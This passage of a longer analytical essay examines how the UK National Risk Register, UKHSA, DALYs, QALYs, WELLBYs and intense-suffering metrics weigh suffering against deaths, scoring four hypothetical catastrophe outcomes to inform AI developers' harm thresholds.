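The British government already counts mental health impacts when it judges how bad a disaster would be. Its National Risk Register compares floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks, cyberattacks and other emergencies so that officials, businesses and charities know what to prepare for. The *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of a classified assessment. It contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's companion document, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

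### Seven dimensions and one score

Each risk is assigned to a government department or agency, which estimates how likely the risk is and how much harm it would do. According to internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), emergency planners send departments a spreadsheet to fill in, and expert groups, including one on human welfare and one on behavioural science, help keep the answers consistent.

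The department scores seven dimensions of impact from 0 to 5, which the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) lists:

- human welfare, meaning deaths, casualties and people who need evacuation or shelter
- behaviour, including public outrage
- essential services, such as transport, healthcare, food, water and energy
- the economy, including lost working hours
- the environment
- security, including the police, armed forces and criminal justice system
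- international effects, such as damage to foreign relations, breaches of international law and displacement of people

Each score depends on the scope, scale and duration of the harm. Officials then combine the seven scores into one.

How the scores are combined matters a great deal for a disaster that causes suffering and little else. A disaster that scores 5 for human welfare and 1 on the other six dimensions averages about 1.6, which is closest to "limited", the second-lowest level. If the highest score decides, the same disaster is catastrophic. The 2025 edition gives no formula, but the UK government's 2026 guide describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the dimensions, which seems closer to using the highest score. The human welfare score could still understate suffering if officials average casualties with deaths and evacuations.

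Scoring public outrage separately keeps it from being used as a measure of the victims' distress. Outrage depends on whether the public hears about the victims and sympathises with them, so the suffering of prisoners in a secret camp might cause none. But outrage still affects the overall score, so a disaster that causes more of it could rank above another with equal suffering.

### Two casualties to a death

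The UK government published these example levels in 2025:

| Level | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

The levels have probably not changed since. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" risk in the 2026 edition still means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions.

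Casualties include people with injuries, illnesses and mental health problems, and two casualties count about the same as one death. The weight on suffering in the general harm function is therefore above zero, but f is still a yes-or-no test. Someone with a broken arm and someone with twenty years of post-traumatic stress each add one casualty. Departments are supposed to consider duration, but the published table does not show how a longer illness would change the count.

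One new risk in the 2026 edition is a cyberattack on a water company that disrupts supplies for months. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the expected harm includes physical and mental health casualties.

The government has not published a rule for when distress makes someone a casualty. Officials probably require something more serious than a week of worry, since that threshold would make almost any large power cut catastrophic, and the 2025 edition rates a regional power failure as only moderate. If they require a diagnosis, they will miss people who never see a doctor, as California's test for psychiatric injury at work would.

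The table's implied price of a death rises with the size of the disaster, because each level multiplies money by ten but deaths by only five. Level 2 starts at nine deaths or £10 million, which is about £1.1 million per death, while level 5 starts at about 1,000 deaths or £10 billion, which is £10 million per death. The implied price of a casualty also rises, from about £600,000 to £5 million, although casualties in a large disaster need not suffer more than those in a small one. As with OpenAI's levels, these are not true exchange rates.

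### Days of critical care

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which deals with epidemics and other health emergencies, has its own scale. Its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (June 2026) assesses 22 health risks. It uses the register's scenarios where the two overlap, but sets the catastrophic level above 5,000 deaths instead of 1,000. By deaths alone, a disaster that kills 800 people is "significant" in the register and "moderate" in the HSRA. UKHSA attributes such differences to its focus on health. Since two parts of one government set different thresholds, there is evidently no natural point at which deaths become catastrophic. The lack of a natural threshold for suffering is therefore a weak objection to setting one.

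UKHSA also counts days of critical care, and its catastrophic level starts at 100,000 days. That level would be reached by 5,000 patients spending 20 days each, or 10,000 spending 10 days each. The measure multiplies people by time, as the harm function does. Based on the threshold for deaths, about 20 days of critical care count as much as one death.

But critical care is a better measure of pressure on hospitals than of suffering. The total includes each day a sedated patient spends on a ventilator, but no days that someone spends at home with severe depression. UKHSA also averages its measures, so a disease that caused many people severe suffering but killed few could end up in the middle of the scale. For example, a disease that scored 5 for critical care and 1 for both deaths and economic cost would average 2.3 across those three measures.

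### Leaving out the least likely versions

Both assessments rate each risk by its reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version after officials set aside highly unlikely ones. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, the 2026 register assumes that up to half the population falls ill and puts the chance of this at 5% to 25% over five years. The UK government acknowledges that more than half could fall ill.

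The government's reason is that preparations should be proportionate. This makes sense for deciding how many hospital beds or vaccines to prepare, since preparing for every conceivable plague would use up money needed for more likely emergencies. But it works badly for estimating total harm when the rare versions are far worse. Suppose an AI failure has a 5% chance of leaving 10,000 people in severe distress for a year, and a 0.01% chance of leaving 50 million people in that state for ten years. Multiplying probability by harm gives 500 person-years of severe distress for the first version and 50,000 for the second. Planners who leave out the second version because it is highly unlikely would miss about 99% of the expected suffering.

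The rule excludes unlikely versions of a risk, but the register still covers unlikely risks. The 2025 edition includes several with less than a 0.2% chance of happening, such as a large accidental release of toxic chemicals from an industrial site. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* also allows extra scenarios for a risk if their impacts differ substantially or they need different plans. Officials could add an extreme AI scenario as a separate entry if they thought it plausible. But the lowest likelihood band has no lower limit, so a chance of one in a thousand would get the same score as one in a billion.

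The top impact level has no ceiling either. If half of Britain's population fell ill, casualties would be more than 15,000 times the catastrophic threshold, but the casualty score would be the same as for 2,001 casualties.

New kinds of disaster are harder still to include because they lack precedents. UKHSA considered its method unsuitable for an entirely hypothetical threat, so it did not assess a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen. It expects such a disease to resemble one of its existing scenarios. The register, however, included the unknown pathogen as a priority. Mass suffering caused by AI is at least as hypothetical, so whether it received a score could depend on which approach officials took.

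### Suffering abroad

Officials focus mainly on domestic impacts, even when a disaster happens abroad. The government does not separately justify this choice, but it follows from the register's purpose, which is to help Britain prepare for risks that may directly affect it and its interests.

In the 2025 edition, a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve Britain or its allies has the same impact score, level 4, as a spell of low temperatures and snow, although the miscalculation could kill or injure vast numbers of people in other countries. Harm to people abroad affects the score mainly through the international dimension, for example if victims become refugees or the attack breaks international law.

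### Why AI has no impact score

The UK government separates acute risks, which are distinct events that may need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which cause harm gradually. It classes AI as chronic. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 chronic risks, including climate change and antimicrobial resistance. For each, officials summarise the evidence, explore possible futures and map the links to other risks. They do not give any of these risks a score comparable to those in the register.

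The register leaves out chronic risks partly because they are so persistent and entangled with one another that estimates of probability and impact become less useful. Governments also usually respond to them by changing policy rather than by mounting an emergency response, and leaving them out keeps the register manageable for emergency planners. AI can still affect the scores indirectly, because departments must show how chronic risks worsen acute ones, as when AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

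This approach suits harms with no clear starting date, such as a gradual rise in loneliness, much better than it suits a sudden loss of control. When asked in February whether the next register would include loss of control, the minister Dan Jarvis replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI already appeared as a chronic risk and that the science department's separate AI risk register covered loss of control. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced new planning for serious incidents involving autonomous AI agents. Such an incident would be an acute risk by the government's own definition, and the announcement warned that it could spread faster and more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle.

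The register's treatment of AI reflects narrow scope rather than neglect, because officials explain the exclusion and have published the alternative analysis. However, that analysis sets no level of harm at which a department must act, and it lacks comparable scores, so nobody can use it to decide whether widespread distress caused by AI deserves more money than flood defences.

AI could also contribute to several emergencies at once, which is hard to capture in scores for single events. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) criticises British resilience plans for dealing with crises one at a time, even though crises may happen together or trigger one another. A family that loses its heating, water and income in the same month may suffer far more than three families that each lose one of them.

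### The test outcomes on the register

These are the levels the four outcomes would reach on the published table if they happened in Britain:

| Outcome | Level | Main obstacle to that score |
|---|---|---|
| A: attack kills 1,000 | 4 for deaths, 5 if there are also more than 2,000 casualties | None |
| B: 100,000 in severe distress for ten years | 5 for casualties | Officials might not treat it as an acute event |
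| C: ten million with moderate depression | 5 for casualties | A gradual rise in depression would be a chronic risk |
| D: a billion farmed animals suffer | None for the suffering | No dimension covers animal welfare |

A is one death short of the catastrophic level, but an attack of that size would very probably injure or traumatise more than 2,000 survivors and witnesses.

If severe distress counts as a mental health impact, which seems likely, B has 50 times as many victims as the catastrophic threshold requires, even though nobody dies. If an armed group or an AI system seized the captives suddenly, officials could treat the seizure as an acute event. They would be less likely to do so if the government had built the detention system over several years, because departments assess their own risks and would be unlikely to list their own policy as a disaster. If the captives were abroad,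 their distress would count for little.

C has 5,000 times the threshold number of victims. They could count as casualties if an acute event such as a pandemic caused their depression, but the same suffering would fall under the chronic analysis and receive no score if it developed gradually through chatbot use.

The nearest entry to D is foot-and-mouth disease, which has an impact score of 4 in the 2025 edition. None of the seven dimensions includes the animals' suffering, so the score presumably reflects lost trade, the cost of controlling the disease and disruption to people's lives. An automated system that made farms cheaper to run might cause none of these, although it could cause public outrage.

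### What AI developers could borrow

The register's inclusion of mental health among casualties is the easiest part for developers to copy, and it would remove the doubt about whether OpenAI's "grave injury" covers severe distress. British departments already estimate psychological harm from disasters that have not happened, as developers would have to do. The underlying assessment is classified, so outsiders have little chance to check the estimates. The register is therefore better evidence that such estimates are practical than that they are accurate.

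Developers could also make duration an explicit part of severity, going further than the register's general instruction to consider it. UKHSA's measure of days of critical care is a useful model, provided the count also includes people outside hospital.

The register provides no weight for the intensity of suffering, because its published levels do not distinguish between casualties. The government's reasons for narrowing the assessment also apply less well to AI developers. A government cannot control the rain, so it can reasonably concentrate on the floods it is able to prepare for. A developer can prevent both likely and unlikely versions of a disaster by not releasing a model. A company with users around the world also lacks the government's reason to count mainly British victims.

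## Health economics and the disability-adjusted life year

The disability-adjusted life year (DALY), health economists' measure of lost healthy life, accounts for how severe an illness is and how long it lasts, which the National Risk Register's published casualty levels do not. The World Health Organization, national health ministries and research funders use DALY rankings to set priorities. Because DALYs cover both death and illness, they can put outcomes A, B and C on one scale.

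### From deaths and illnesses to DALYs

A DALY total has two parts:

DALYs = YLL + YLD

YLL stands for years of life lost. It is the number of deaths multiplied by the years each person could still have expected to live. YLD stands for years lived with disability, and covers the living:

YLD = cases × duration × disability weight

"Disability" means any loss of health, including pain and depression. The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Two years of an illness with a weight of 0.5 therefore add one DALY, the same as dying a year early. In terms of the general harm function, DALYs give money no weight, count each death as the years of life lost, and use the disability weight as f.

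Most DALY figures come from the Global Burden of Disease study, which covers 375 diseases and injuries in 204 countries and territories. Its latest results on mental illness show how much a count of deaths can miss. In *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023*, the GBD 2023 Mental Disorder Collaborators (2026) estimate that 1.17 billion people had a mental disorder in 2023. They attribute only 237 deaths to these disorders, all from anorexia, because they count suicides separately as injuries. Those deaths account for 13,300 years of life lost, or about 56 years each. But mental disorders accounted for 171 million DALYs, 6.1% of the world total, and for more years lived with disability than any other group of conditions. If the average death represents 45 lost years of life, 171 million DALYs are equivalent to 3.8 million deaths.

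### How survey answers become weights

The disability weights come from surveys of about 61,000 people, conducted in nine countries and online. Respondents read short descriptions of two imaginary people and choose the healthier one. The description of severe depression, for example, mentions overwhelming sadness, an inability to function and a wish to die. Respondents don't have to put a number on an illness, which most people would find hard.

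Researchers then infer the distance between two conditions from how much respondents disagree. If half choose each person, the conditions are about equally bad. If nearly everyone makes the same choice, the conditions are far apart. The statistical model, a probit regression, assumes that

share who call X healthier than Y = Φ(x − y)

where x and y are the health scores of the two conditions and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A gap of zero means an even split, a gap of one means that 84% agree, and a gap of two means that 98% agree.

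These scores have no fixed point for full health or death, so to turn them into weights the researchers also asked some internet respondents to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent illness. If people think that preventing 2,000 cases of a lifelong illness does as much good as saving 1,000 people from death, the illness has a weight of 0.5. *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) used such answers for 30 conditions to convert the scores of all 220 in the study. The conversion used a logit scale, ln(w / (1 − w)), which can take any value while the weight w stays between 0 and 1.

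This last step is the weakest. It depends on a small number of answers from volunteers, and 93% of the internet respondents had higher education. When researchers put similar questions to the general public in four European countries, many people seemed to answer at random. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, therefore kept the earlier answers for this step. The surveys are better evidence for ranking severe depression as worse than migraine than for comparing either with death. Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, tried the simpler approach of including "being dead" among the states that people compared.

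These are some of the weights from the 2015 study, which the Global Burden of Disease study still uses:

| Condition | Weight | 95% uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| Acute schizophrenia (the highest weight) | 0.778 | 0.606–0.900 |
| Severe depression | 0.658 | 0.477–0.807 |
| Terminal cancer without medication | 0.569 | 0.389–0.727 |
| Severe anxiety | 0.523 | 0.362–0.677 |
| Migraine, during an attack | 0.441 | 0.294–0.588 |
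| Moderate depression | 0.396 | 0.267–0.531 |
| Most severe low back pain, with leg pain | 0.384 | 0.256–0.518 |
| Mild depression | 0.145 | 0.099–0.209 |

A few words in the description of a condition can greatly change its disability weight. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215 after researchers mentioned its effects on communication and relationships. The weight for a treated spinal injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296 when they added incontinence to the description.

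Duration made little difference to the answers. Scores from respondents who imagined conditions lasting a week had a correlation of 0.98 with scores from those who imagined the same conditions lasting a lifetime. This supports using one weight per condition however long it lasts, but it does not show that ten years of misery are exactly ten times as bad as one, because both people in each comparison were ill for the same length of time.

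### Scoring the four outcomes

With these weights, the DALY scores of the test outcomes take one line each:

| Outcome | Calculation | DALYs |
|---|---|---|
| A: attack kills 1,000 | 1,000 deaths × 45 years | 45,000 |
| B: 100,000 in severe distress for ten years | 100,000 people × 10 years × 0.658 | 658,000 |
| C: ten million with moderate depression | 10,000,000 people × 1 year × 0.396 | 3,960,000 |
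| D: a billion farmed animals suffer | No human illness or death | 0 |

The figure of 45 years per death is about right if the victims are in their early forties on average. The score for A leaves out the injured and bereaved.

Outcome B scores almost 15 times as high as A, although nobody dies in B. Its score equals that of about 14,600 deaths, which is about seven times OpenAI's higher threshold if "thousands" means 2,000. On these weights, about 68 years of severe depression are as bad as one death, whereas the distress threshold suggested earlier for OpenAI implies 500 years.

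C scores six times as high as B, and no change to B's weight could reverse the ranking. Even with a weight of 1, equivalent to death, B would total one million DALYs, less than the 1.45 million for ten million people with only mild depression.

This ranking can be defended, since the study's description of moderate depression includes constant sadness and occasional thoughts of self-harm, and C contains ten times as many person-years as B. But it depends on treating a year of severe depression as only 1.7 times as bad as a year of moderate depression. Anyone who would accept two years of moderate depression to avoid one severe year gives severe depression more weight than that. The calculation also counts ten years of misery for one person as no worse than one year for each of ten people, although long confinement may well do damage that ten separate one-year confinements would not.

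The score for B assumes that the captives' distress is like severe depression. If it were closer to moderate anxiety, which has a weight of 0.133, the score would fall to 133,000 DALYs. Captives who were frightened, bored and cut off from their families but had no diagnosable illness would add almost nothing to the score, because losing one's freedom is not a health condition.

D scores zero because the Global Burden of Disease study covers only people. That is reasonable for a study of human health, but the animals' total depends heavily on whether the measure includes them. With a weight of 0.001 per animal, a billion animals suffering for a year would add a million DALYs, more than B's total.

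### The ceiling at death

No condition can have a disability weight above 1, so a year of the worst agony can never count for more than a year lost to death. This limit comes from the method. Respondents choose the healthier of two living people, so they cannot express the view that some lives are worse than death, and the logit scale keeps every weight below 1 whatever they answer.

Combining conditions does not break through the ceiling either. The Global Burden of Disease study multiplies the health that remains after each illness. Someone with both severe depression and the worst back pain has a combined weight of

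1 − (1 − 0.658) × (1 − 0.384) = 0.789

whereas the two weights add up to 1.042. It makes sense to say that a person cannot lose more than all of their health. It makes less sense for suffering, since pain can make depression harder to bear.

The weights also differ little between very bad conditions. The weight for terminal cancer is 0.569 without medication and 0.540 with it. A year of medication for a dying patient therefore averts only 0.029 DALYs, or about eleven days of healthy life. Many people would give up far more healthy life than that to avoid dying in pain.

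### Negative scores in the QALY

The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is the DALY's counterpart for measuring benefits. It is one year of life multiplied by a score for its quality, with 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. Unlike a disability weight, the score can be negative. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses QALYs to compare treatments when it assesses whether they are good value for the health service in England.

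NICE prefers to measure quality of life with a questionnaire, the EQ-5D. Patients report how severe their problems are in five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version has five levels for each area, giving 3,125 possible health states. Researchers use interviews with the public to derive a formula, known as a value set, that turns each state into a score.

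The interviews use a method called the time trade-off. An interviewer asks people to choose between ten years in a given state of health and a shorter life in full health, and varies the length of the shorter life until they have no preference. If someone finds six healthy years as good as ten years in the given state, that state gets a score of 6/10, or 0.6.

This question does not work for a state that someone considers worse than death, because they would prefer any healthy life to it, however short. Researchers now usually add ten healthy years before the ten bad ones. Suppose a person finds this twenty-year life only as good as four healthy years. They would give up six healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, so the score is (4 − 10)/10 = −0.6. The lowest possible score is −1, for someone who would give up all ten healthy years, and the method cannot record that a person would give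 up more.

Interviewers in the 1990s used a different question for such states. They asked people to compare immediate death with y years in the bad state followed by recovery and 10 − y healthy years. If the two are equally good and death scores 0, the score v of the bad state must satisfy

v × y + (10 − y) = 0, so v = −(10 − y)/y

Someone who would accept no more than three months of the bad state, followed by nine years and nine months of full health, gives that state a score of −39. A few such answers would dominate any average. Researchers therefore rescaled the negative scores to −(10 − y)/10, where y is the number of years in the bad state, which turns −39 into −0.975.

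That rescaling, which researchers introduced to keep extreme answers from dominating the average, can help decide whether B or C ranks as worse. Suppose a year of moderate depression takes away 0.396 QALYs, the same as its disability weight. B outranks C only if each year of confinement takes away more than 3.96 QALYs, which requires a score below −2.96. If scores cannot go below −1, a year can take away at most two QALYs, so B can never outrank C. Without that limit, B would outrank C if people thought that two and a half years of the confinement, followed by seven and a half healthy years, were no better than immediate death, as some might well say about a brutal prison.

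The three British value sets show how much the choice of method matters:

| Value set | Lowest score | Status at NICE |
|---|---|---|
| UK, from 1990s interviews | −0.594 | In use until August 2026 |
| England, published 2018 | −0.285 | Rejected |
| UK, published 2026 | −0.567 | In use since 27 August 2026 |

*Valuing health-related quality of life* presented the 2018 value set, in which only 5.1% of health states were rated worse than death, compared with over a third in the set from the 1990s. NICE rejected the 2018 set after independent reviewers raised concerns about its data and modelling, and recommended a new study with stricter checks. Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues (2026) report that study in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, for which they interviewed 1,200 adults about 102 health states. NICE has adopted the results (*EQ-5D population norms for England*).

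A year in the worst state now loses 1.567 QALYs compared with a year in full health, while a year lost to death loses 1. The Office of Health Economics' *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* points out that value sets with similar lowest scores can still differ greatly in their scores for less severe states. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) describes a reanalysis of 39 past decisions using the new value set. The cost of gaining one QALY fell by a median of 12% for cancer drugs. It rose by a median of 59% for drugs that relieve other conditions without extending life, such as treatments for migraine and eczema. Many states of illness have higher scores in the new value set, so extra years spent ill count for more and relief from illness counts for less, even though the set gives more relative weight to anxiety and depression. Relieving suffering can therefore lose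 priority because survey methods and public attitudes have changed, even if no one has decided that suffering matters less.

Economists also dispute whether death belongs at zero. The Office of Health Economics (2020) describes this as a convention that forces negative scores on any state worse than death. *Setting Dead at Zero?* contrasts the convention with physical quantities such as mass, where zero means there is none. It notes that most people think some states are worse than death, so death divides the quality scale into good and bad states rather than marking the bottom. The location of zero matters a great deal when comparing A with either B or C, but is irrelevant when comparing B with C, since both involve only a loss of quality among people who stay alive.

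### Life satisfaction and the neutral point

A newer unit, the WELLBY, covers more than health. One WELLBY is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. People may be dissatisfied because they are ill, lonely, poor or locked up, so the captives in B would count even if they had no diagnosis.

If each captive's life satisfaction fell from 7 to 2, B would cause a loss of five million WELLBYs. If moderate depression lowered life satisfaction by two points, C would cause a loss of 20 million. As with DALYs, B is unlikely to rank first. Even if every captive's score fell from 10 to 0, the loss in B would be ten million WELLBYs, and C would match that if each person lost one point.

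To count a death in WELLBYs, one has to choose a neutral point, the level of life satisfaction at which being alive is neither good nor bad for someone. Dupret and Plant, of the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, compare the options in a September 2026 paper. Leaving aside grief and uncertainty about the future, the loss from a death is

years lost × (life satisfaction − neutral point)

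Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, give the example of a person who would live another 30 years with wellbeing of 7 out of 10. Saving this same person is worth 60 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 5 and 150 if it is 2.

Surveys have not settled the matter. Eight estimates range from 0.56 to 6.05, with an average of 2.82, and much of the difference comes from how the question is worded. In one British pilot survey, respondents put the point where life stops being worth living at 1.26, but the point between satisfied and dissatisfied at 5.30.

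The choice affects both the deaths in A and the meaning of the captives' lives in B:

| Neutral point | Loss from the deaths in A, at 7 out of 10 | Value of one captive's ten years at 2 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 290,000 WELLBYs | +14 |
| 2.82 | 188,000 WELLBYs | −8 |
| 5 | 90,000 WELLBYs | −30 |
| 6.05 | 43,000 WELLBYs | −41 |

B is worse than A in every row because its loss of five million WELLBYs does not depend on the neutral point. With a neutral point of 0.56, the years in confinement are still better than not being alive, but with the other three neutral points, they are worse.

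Dupret and Plant see problems with setting the neutral point at either 5 or 0. A neutral point of 5 implies that extending the lives of the many people below 5 would be bad for them. A neutral point of 0 implies that no life could be bad, even one of constant agony, because the scale has no negative numbers. Anything in between avoids the worst of both problems but lacks a theoretical justification. They suggest that the right neutral point may depend on what wellbeing is. If it consists of happiness, 5 on a happiness scale is a natural choice, but if it consists of satisfaction with one's life, people may be entitled to set their own. Dupret and Plant recommend showing how results change with different neutral points, which seems right for any harm metric that compares suffering with death.

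### Extra weight for the worst off

DALYs, QALYs and WELLBYs all give a unit of loss the same weight whoever suffers it. NICE, however, officially gives extra weight to people who are badly off, through a severity modifier that multiplies the QALYs from some treatments by 1.2 or 1.7.

NICE gives extra weight to QALYs from treatment when patients stand to lose enough future health. For example, a patient who would expect ten more QALYs without a disease but only one with it loses 90%. This exceeds the lower cutoff of 85%, so NICE multiplies the QALYs from treatment by 1.2. If the loss reached 95%, the multiplier would be 1.7. Patients can also qualify based on the total number of QALYs they stand to lose, with a multiplier of 1.2 from 12 QALYs and 1.7 from 18.

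This differs from giving extra weight to intense suffering. A patient who will soon die painlessly can qualify, because early death is a loss of health, while someone who faces three months of agony and then recovers fully usually cannot. If the captives in B had 45 years left to live, each would lose about 6.6 QALYs to ten years of severe depression, or 15% of their remaining healthy life, so they would not reach either cutoff. Even with the larger multiplier, B would rise only to about 1.1 million, less than a third of C.

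The public seems willing to give severity more weight than NICE does. *Is NICE Too Severe With Severity?* reports a survey of 997 people in England and Wales. On average, they considered a disease severe if it took about 50% of a patient's future health and very severe if it took about 65%. They also gave more weight to treating worse-off patients, with a median maximum of 1.75 times the usual value. That maximum is close to NICE's 1.7, but respondents would apply it to many more people.

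The Office of Health Economics carried out the survey, and Pharmacy.biz's *People willing to pay more for medicines to treat severe conditions* reports that the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry commissioned and paid for it. Drug companies stand to gain from more generous multipliers, which is a good reason to repeat the study, though it doesn't make the answers wrong. According to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026), NICE and the health department have commissioned a larger survey that could inform the weights.

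NICE also has to consider patients with less severe conditions. When the modifier replaced an earlier one for end-of-life treatments in 2022, NICE required the change to be cost-neutral. It explains that a larger modifier would have displaced more care for other patients.

### Health, suffering and disability

A basic objection to using DALYs in a harm metric is that they measure health, not suffering. Salomon, Vos and colleagues deliberately asked only about health loss, which they distinguished from welfare loss, a category that includes everything that makes life worse. Disability weights can therefore overstate or understate suffering. For example, complete hearing loss has a higher weight (0.215) than moderate anxiety (0.133), although a deaf person may be content and an anxious person by definition is not.

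Husøy, Adarmouch and colleagues (2026), who research headache, make a detailed case of this kind in *Headache disorders and the Global Burden of Disease study*. They point out that the weights come from the public's judgments of short descriptions that avoided subjective terms, not from patients' accounts of their own condition. The Global Burden of Disease study also leaves out the dread of the next attack, which can last much longer than the attacks themselves. It has no weight for cluster headache, which features prominently in proposed metrics of extreme pain. Including cluster headache would barely change the global total, because fewer than one person in a thousand has it, but the omission matters for assessing how bad the worst pain is.

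The best reason to measure health is that people in different societies judge it in similar ways. In the 2012 study, the results of each survey correlated with the combined results at 0.9 or higher, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. Welfare depends more on circumstances, such as whether a sick person has insurance or family support. The gap between health and suffering is also fairly small for mental illness, because the descriptions of depression and anxiety consist largely of distress. DALYs are therefore a reasonable guide to an outcome like C, but they capture grief, fear and captivity poorly, which is a serious weakness for B.

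Husøy and colleagues think researchers could base the disability weights for headache on patients' own reports, using data from 75,000 people, but they acknowledge that this would be a major change of method. A harm metric that adopted the change would keep the DALY formula and replace only the weights.

Disability-rights advocates object that these measures treat disabled people's lives as worth less. The measures do so when planners use them to count healthy years gained. Suppose a hospital can save only one of two people, each of whom would live another 40 years. One is in full health, and the other has a treated spinal injury with a disability weight of 0.296. Saving the first adds 40 healthy years, while saving the second adds about 28. NICE expects that its new value set could disadvantage some people with chronic and disabling conditions, because treatments for them may look less cost-effective.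 It plans to limit this effect by using the flexibility its committees already have.

Defenders of the DALY reply that a disability weight measures a loss of health, not the value of a person. Without such weights, preventing or curing a disabling disease would appear to achieve nothing unless it also saved lives. An AI harm metric could avoid the unfairness in the hospital example by copying a rule from the Global Burden of Disease study, which uses the same life expectancy for everyone of a given age when it counts deaths. Under this rule, an attack that kills 1,000 disabled people scores as high as one that kills 1,000 others of the same ages.

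Who should set the weights is harder to settle. Salomon, Vos and colleagues preferred the general public, partly because people with chronic conditions often adapt to them and may then understate how much health they have lost. Disability advocates can answer that if people have adapted and live well, outsiders are overestimating the harm. For a measure of suffering, the advocates seem to have the better argument, because being content is good evidence that someone is not suffering. But people can also adapt to mistreatment. A captive in B might report much less distress after eight years than in the first month, and a metric based only on such reports would score the later years as milder. Asking former captives to look back, or asking the public as well, would provide a check, though neither group knows exactly what the captive feels at the time.

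## Whether intense suffering should count for more

An hour of surgery without anaesthesia adds almost nothing to a DALY total. Even at the maximum disability weight of 1, it counts as 1/8,760 of a healthy year, although most people would give up far more than an hour of life to avoid it. Parra (2025), in *How much should we value averting a Day Lived in Extreme Suffering*, uses this kind of case to argue that extreme suffering needs its own metrics. Researchers have proposed several, for animals as well as people. Some only record intense suffering separately, while others give it extra weight, which makes f curve upward in the general harm function.

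### Metrics that put intensity first

The Welfare Footprint Project, a research group that studies the welfare of farmed animals, sorts pain into four grades. The definitions in Welfare Footprint Project's *Pain Intensity Categories* depend mainly on how far the pain disrupts normal behaviour:

| Grade | What the pain is like |
|---|---|
| Annoying | Only a discomfort |
| Hurtful | Clouds focus but allows basic tasks |
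| Disabling | Continuously distressing, prevents most enjoyment |
| Excruciating | Normally intolerable even for a few seconds |

Researchers estimate how long an affected animal spends in each grade of pain, then multiply by the share of animals affected. In an example from the Welfare Footprint Project, a condition causes 10 hours of Disabling pain and affects 70% of a population, so the average member spends 7 hours in Disabling pain.

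The Welfare Footprint Project usually reports the time spent in each grade of pain separately and leaves the weighting to the reader. This works well when one option is worse in every grade, because it is then worse however the grades are weighted. The project's estimates for two ways of stunning chickens before slaughter are an example. With effective electrical stunning, the average bird spends an estimated 62 seconds in Hurtful pain, 70 in Disabling pain and one in Excruciating pain. When the slaughterhouse sets the current to limit damage to the carcass, the estimates rise to 68, 156 and 70 seconds.

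Comparing two options requires weighting pain by intensity when one causes more agony and the other more mild pain. A commenter on *Short agony or long ache*, an online post about such comparisons, objected that donors and retailers need a single figure, such as a 40% to 60% cut in suffering. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, calculates such totals by converting time spent in other grades of pain into "disabling-equivalent" hours, so which option counts as worse in these cases depends on its conversion rates.

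For people, Jonathan Leighton of the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS) proposes counting years lived with severe suffering (about 7 out of 10 and above) separately from days lived with extreme suffering (about 9 and above) in *The Tango of Ethics* (Leighton, 2023). Separate counts keep a small amount of agony from being lost in a total made up mostly of moderate suffering. Within each count, though, f is a yes-or-no test, so a year at 6.9 adds nothing to the severe count, and a day at 10 adds no more to the extreme count than a day at 9.

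If the captives in outcome B suffer at level 8, they add a million years to the severe count and nothing to the extreme count. Outcome C, a year of moderate depression for ten million people, adds nothing to either count if everyone stays at level 5. Outcome A adds very little because its 1,000 victims die within an hour. These counts can therefore only supplement a measure of deaths.

A much larger research programme, led by a Lancet commission on palliative care, measures serious health-related suffering. The commission calls suffering serious if it limits how a person functions and can't be relieved without medical care. Researchers take the number of people who have or die from diseases such as cancer and dementia, and estimate what share of them suffer seriously. *Global Assessment of Palliative Care Need* (2024) describes the method and suggests improvements for a third version.

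*The evolution of serious health-related suffering from 1990 to 2021* (Knaul, Arreola-Ornelas and colleagues, 2025) updated the commission's figures. Need for palliative care rose by 74% over that period, and population growth explains only half of the rise, according to Scimex's *Global demand for palliative care has risen by 74%*. *Towards opioid access without excess* reports that more than 50 million people in low- and middle-income countries experience serious health-related suffering. These numbers are a good guide to where hospitals need morphine, but they count people without measuring how intense their pain is. They also depend heavily on method. Earlier estimates of how many children need palliative care ranged from 1.2 million to 21 million, while ICPCN's *Palliative Care for Children* describes a new study that puts the number with serious suffering at 10.6 million.

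The commission proposed going further with a suffering-adjusted life year, modelled on the DALY. Leighton considers it an improvement but too crude to measure the worst suffering.

### The burden of cluster headache

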